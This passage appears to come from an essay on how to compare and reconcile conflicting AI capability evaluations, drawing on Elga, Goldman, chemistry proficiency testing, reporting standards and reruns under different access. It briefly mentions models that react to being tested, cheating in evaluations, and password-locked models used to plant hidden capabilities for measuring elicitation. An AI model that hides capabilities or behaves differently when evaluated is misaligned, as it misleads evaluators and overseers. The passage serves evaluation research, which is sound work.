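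Outside readers and embedded evaluators have different evidence, so another of Elga's ideas fits them better. Suppose a weather forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5 per cent, unaware that the listener has been seeding the clouds. The listener should ask what the forecaster would say if told about the seeding. Similarly, a reader who learns of a benchmark flaw that METR didn't know about should ask what METR would have estimated had it known. Elga adds that nobody deserves complete deference, since a listener who heard a forecast of raining eggplants should conclude only that the forecaster was crazy.

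#### Checking secret claims later

Goldman lists five things a non-expert can use to choose between experts: their arguments, whether other experts agree, their credentials or ratings, their interests, and their track records. Secrecy makes the arguments hard to assess, so the other four matter more.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best guide, because claims that only experts can assess today may become easy to check later. Few people can predict an eclipse, but anyone nearby can see whether it happens. Likewise, outsiders can't check a claim about an unreleased model's abilities until the model is released. An embedded evaluator can build a track record by making specific, dated claims, even if the evidence remains secret.

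### What laboratories do

Chemists have a routine way to compare laboratories that measure the same thing, called proficiency testing. An organiser sends samples of one material to all the laboratories, as Thompson, Ellison and Wood describe in *The International Harmonized Protocol for the Proficiency Testing of Analytical Chemistry Laboratories* (2006). The organiser first has to check that the samples are alike, and Chemical Proficiency Testing's *Statistical Manual* (2019), from an Australian government programme, sets out how. Each laboratory then gets a z-score:

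z = (laboratory's result − reference value) / expected spread

By convention, a z-score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one below −3 or above 3 calls for action. The testing company iis takes the expected spread from an accepted test method, so a laboratory can compare its scores over time.

A similar formula compares two laboratories directly, using each one's stated uncertainty, u:

difference in results / √(u₁² + u₂²)

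If the scores of 49 and 66 each had a standard uncertainty of 3 points, the difference would be about 4 times the combined uncertainty. Chance would be a poor explanation, and the teams should look for a difference in method or access. If each uncertainty were 8 points, the ratio would be only 1.5, and chance alone might explain the difference.

The comparison with chemistry is limited in three ways. A model's score often rises with its token budget, whereas the amount of lead in a water sample doesn't depend on how much the laboratory spends. Some models also react to being tested, which lead can't do, although laboratories generally know when they are taking part in a proficiency test. Finally, frontier models have no accepted test method that could supply the expected spread.

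The biggest problem is the reference value. Organisers of chemical tests often use the participants' consensus, which works if errors go in both directions. In AI, most teams may underestimate a model because of weak elicitation. If nine teams score about 50, the tenth gets an accurate 66, and the expected spread is 5, the tenth team's z-score is 3.2 and the procedure would flag the best measurement as a mistake.

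Password-locked models could provide a better reference. An organiser could send several teams a mix of locked and ordinary models, give the teams different levels of access, and count their misses and false alarms. The Bayes calculation would then use measured rates instead of invented ones, at least for planted locks.

### What a report must state

Readers can make these comparisons only if each team reports how it got its result. OpenAI's May 2026 paper calls for reporting the claim, the test's content, the system tested, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for distorted results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, also calls for the number of runs, the uncertainty, and whether the reported score is the highest, or most concerning, that the team obtained under any conditions. Without that last item, readers can't tell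 whether a team left out its most alarming result.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that reports state how much confidence they justify. At the lower of its four assurance levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, which isn't yet feasible, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper also recommends that findings list the assumptions they depend on and lapse when those assumptions no longer hold.

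| What the report should state | What it tells a reader comparing two results |
|---|---|
| The exact claim, with examples of the tasks | Whether the teams answered the same question |
| Snapshot, reasoning setting, tools, scaffold and safeguards | Whether they tested the same system |
| Tokens, attempts, time and cost | Whether one team simply spent more |
| Each change in elicitation and its effect | Whether the score was still rising |
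| Number of runs, uncertainty and highest score | Whether chance or selective reporting could explain the gap |
| Cheating, refusals, contamination and signs of test awareness, and how they affected the score | Whether either score is too high or too low |
| Access, refused requests, redactions and conflicts of interest | What the team couldn't see or say |
| Reliance on the company's statements, and when the finding lapses | How far to trust it, and for how long |

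The evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, mainly covers the terms of access and conflicts of interest, while OpenAI's list mainly covers the test. A report needs both, because readers need the terms of access to learn that the developer refused a request for the training data, and the details of the test to understand a low token limit.

Some details are too dangerous to publish. According to AISI, Canada's AI safety institute argues for maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but would withhold sensitive test data and techniques for getting past safeguards. Evaluators can still share these details privately with another team.

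### How two teams can settle it

The easiest remedy is to exchange transcripts. Each team can check the other's successes for cheating and its failures for refusals, broken tools or exhausted budgets. Results for each task are also much more useful than a total score, because they show whether the teams failed on the same tasks. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for making such data standard.

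If the transcripts don't explain the gap, each team can rerun its tests under the other's access. Suppose the scores of 49 and 66 came from teams with different tests as well as different access, and the reruns gave these invented results on the same snapshot:

| | With API access | With deep access |
|---|---|---|
| API team's tests | 49 | 61 |
| Deep-access team's tests | 53 | 66 |

Deep access raises the score by 12 or 13 points, and the deep-access team's tests raise it by 4 or 5, so most of the 17-point gap comes from access. This comparison requires the developer to keep the old snapshot available and let the API team's tests run with deeper access. The developer may also have to let the teams discuss confidential results. The AI Evaluator Forum also wants developers to let evaluators report where they disagree with the company's own employees.

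A rerun takes time and money, so it makes most sense when the result could change a decision. If both scores are far below the level at which a developer would add safeguards, the teams may reasonably leave the disagreement unresolved.

Some disagreements are about things that nobody can rerun, such as how fast a company's research is progressing. The teams can instead agree on what each view predicts. For example, if Anthropic's recent acceleration lasts, its benchmark index should rise about twice as much in the next six months as it would after a one-off jump. Before the new scores arrive, the teams would also have to agree on which models count, how to date them, and what to conclude from a rise between the two predictions.
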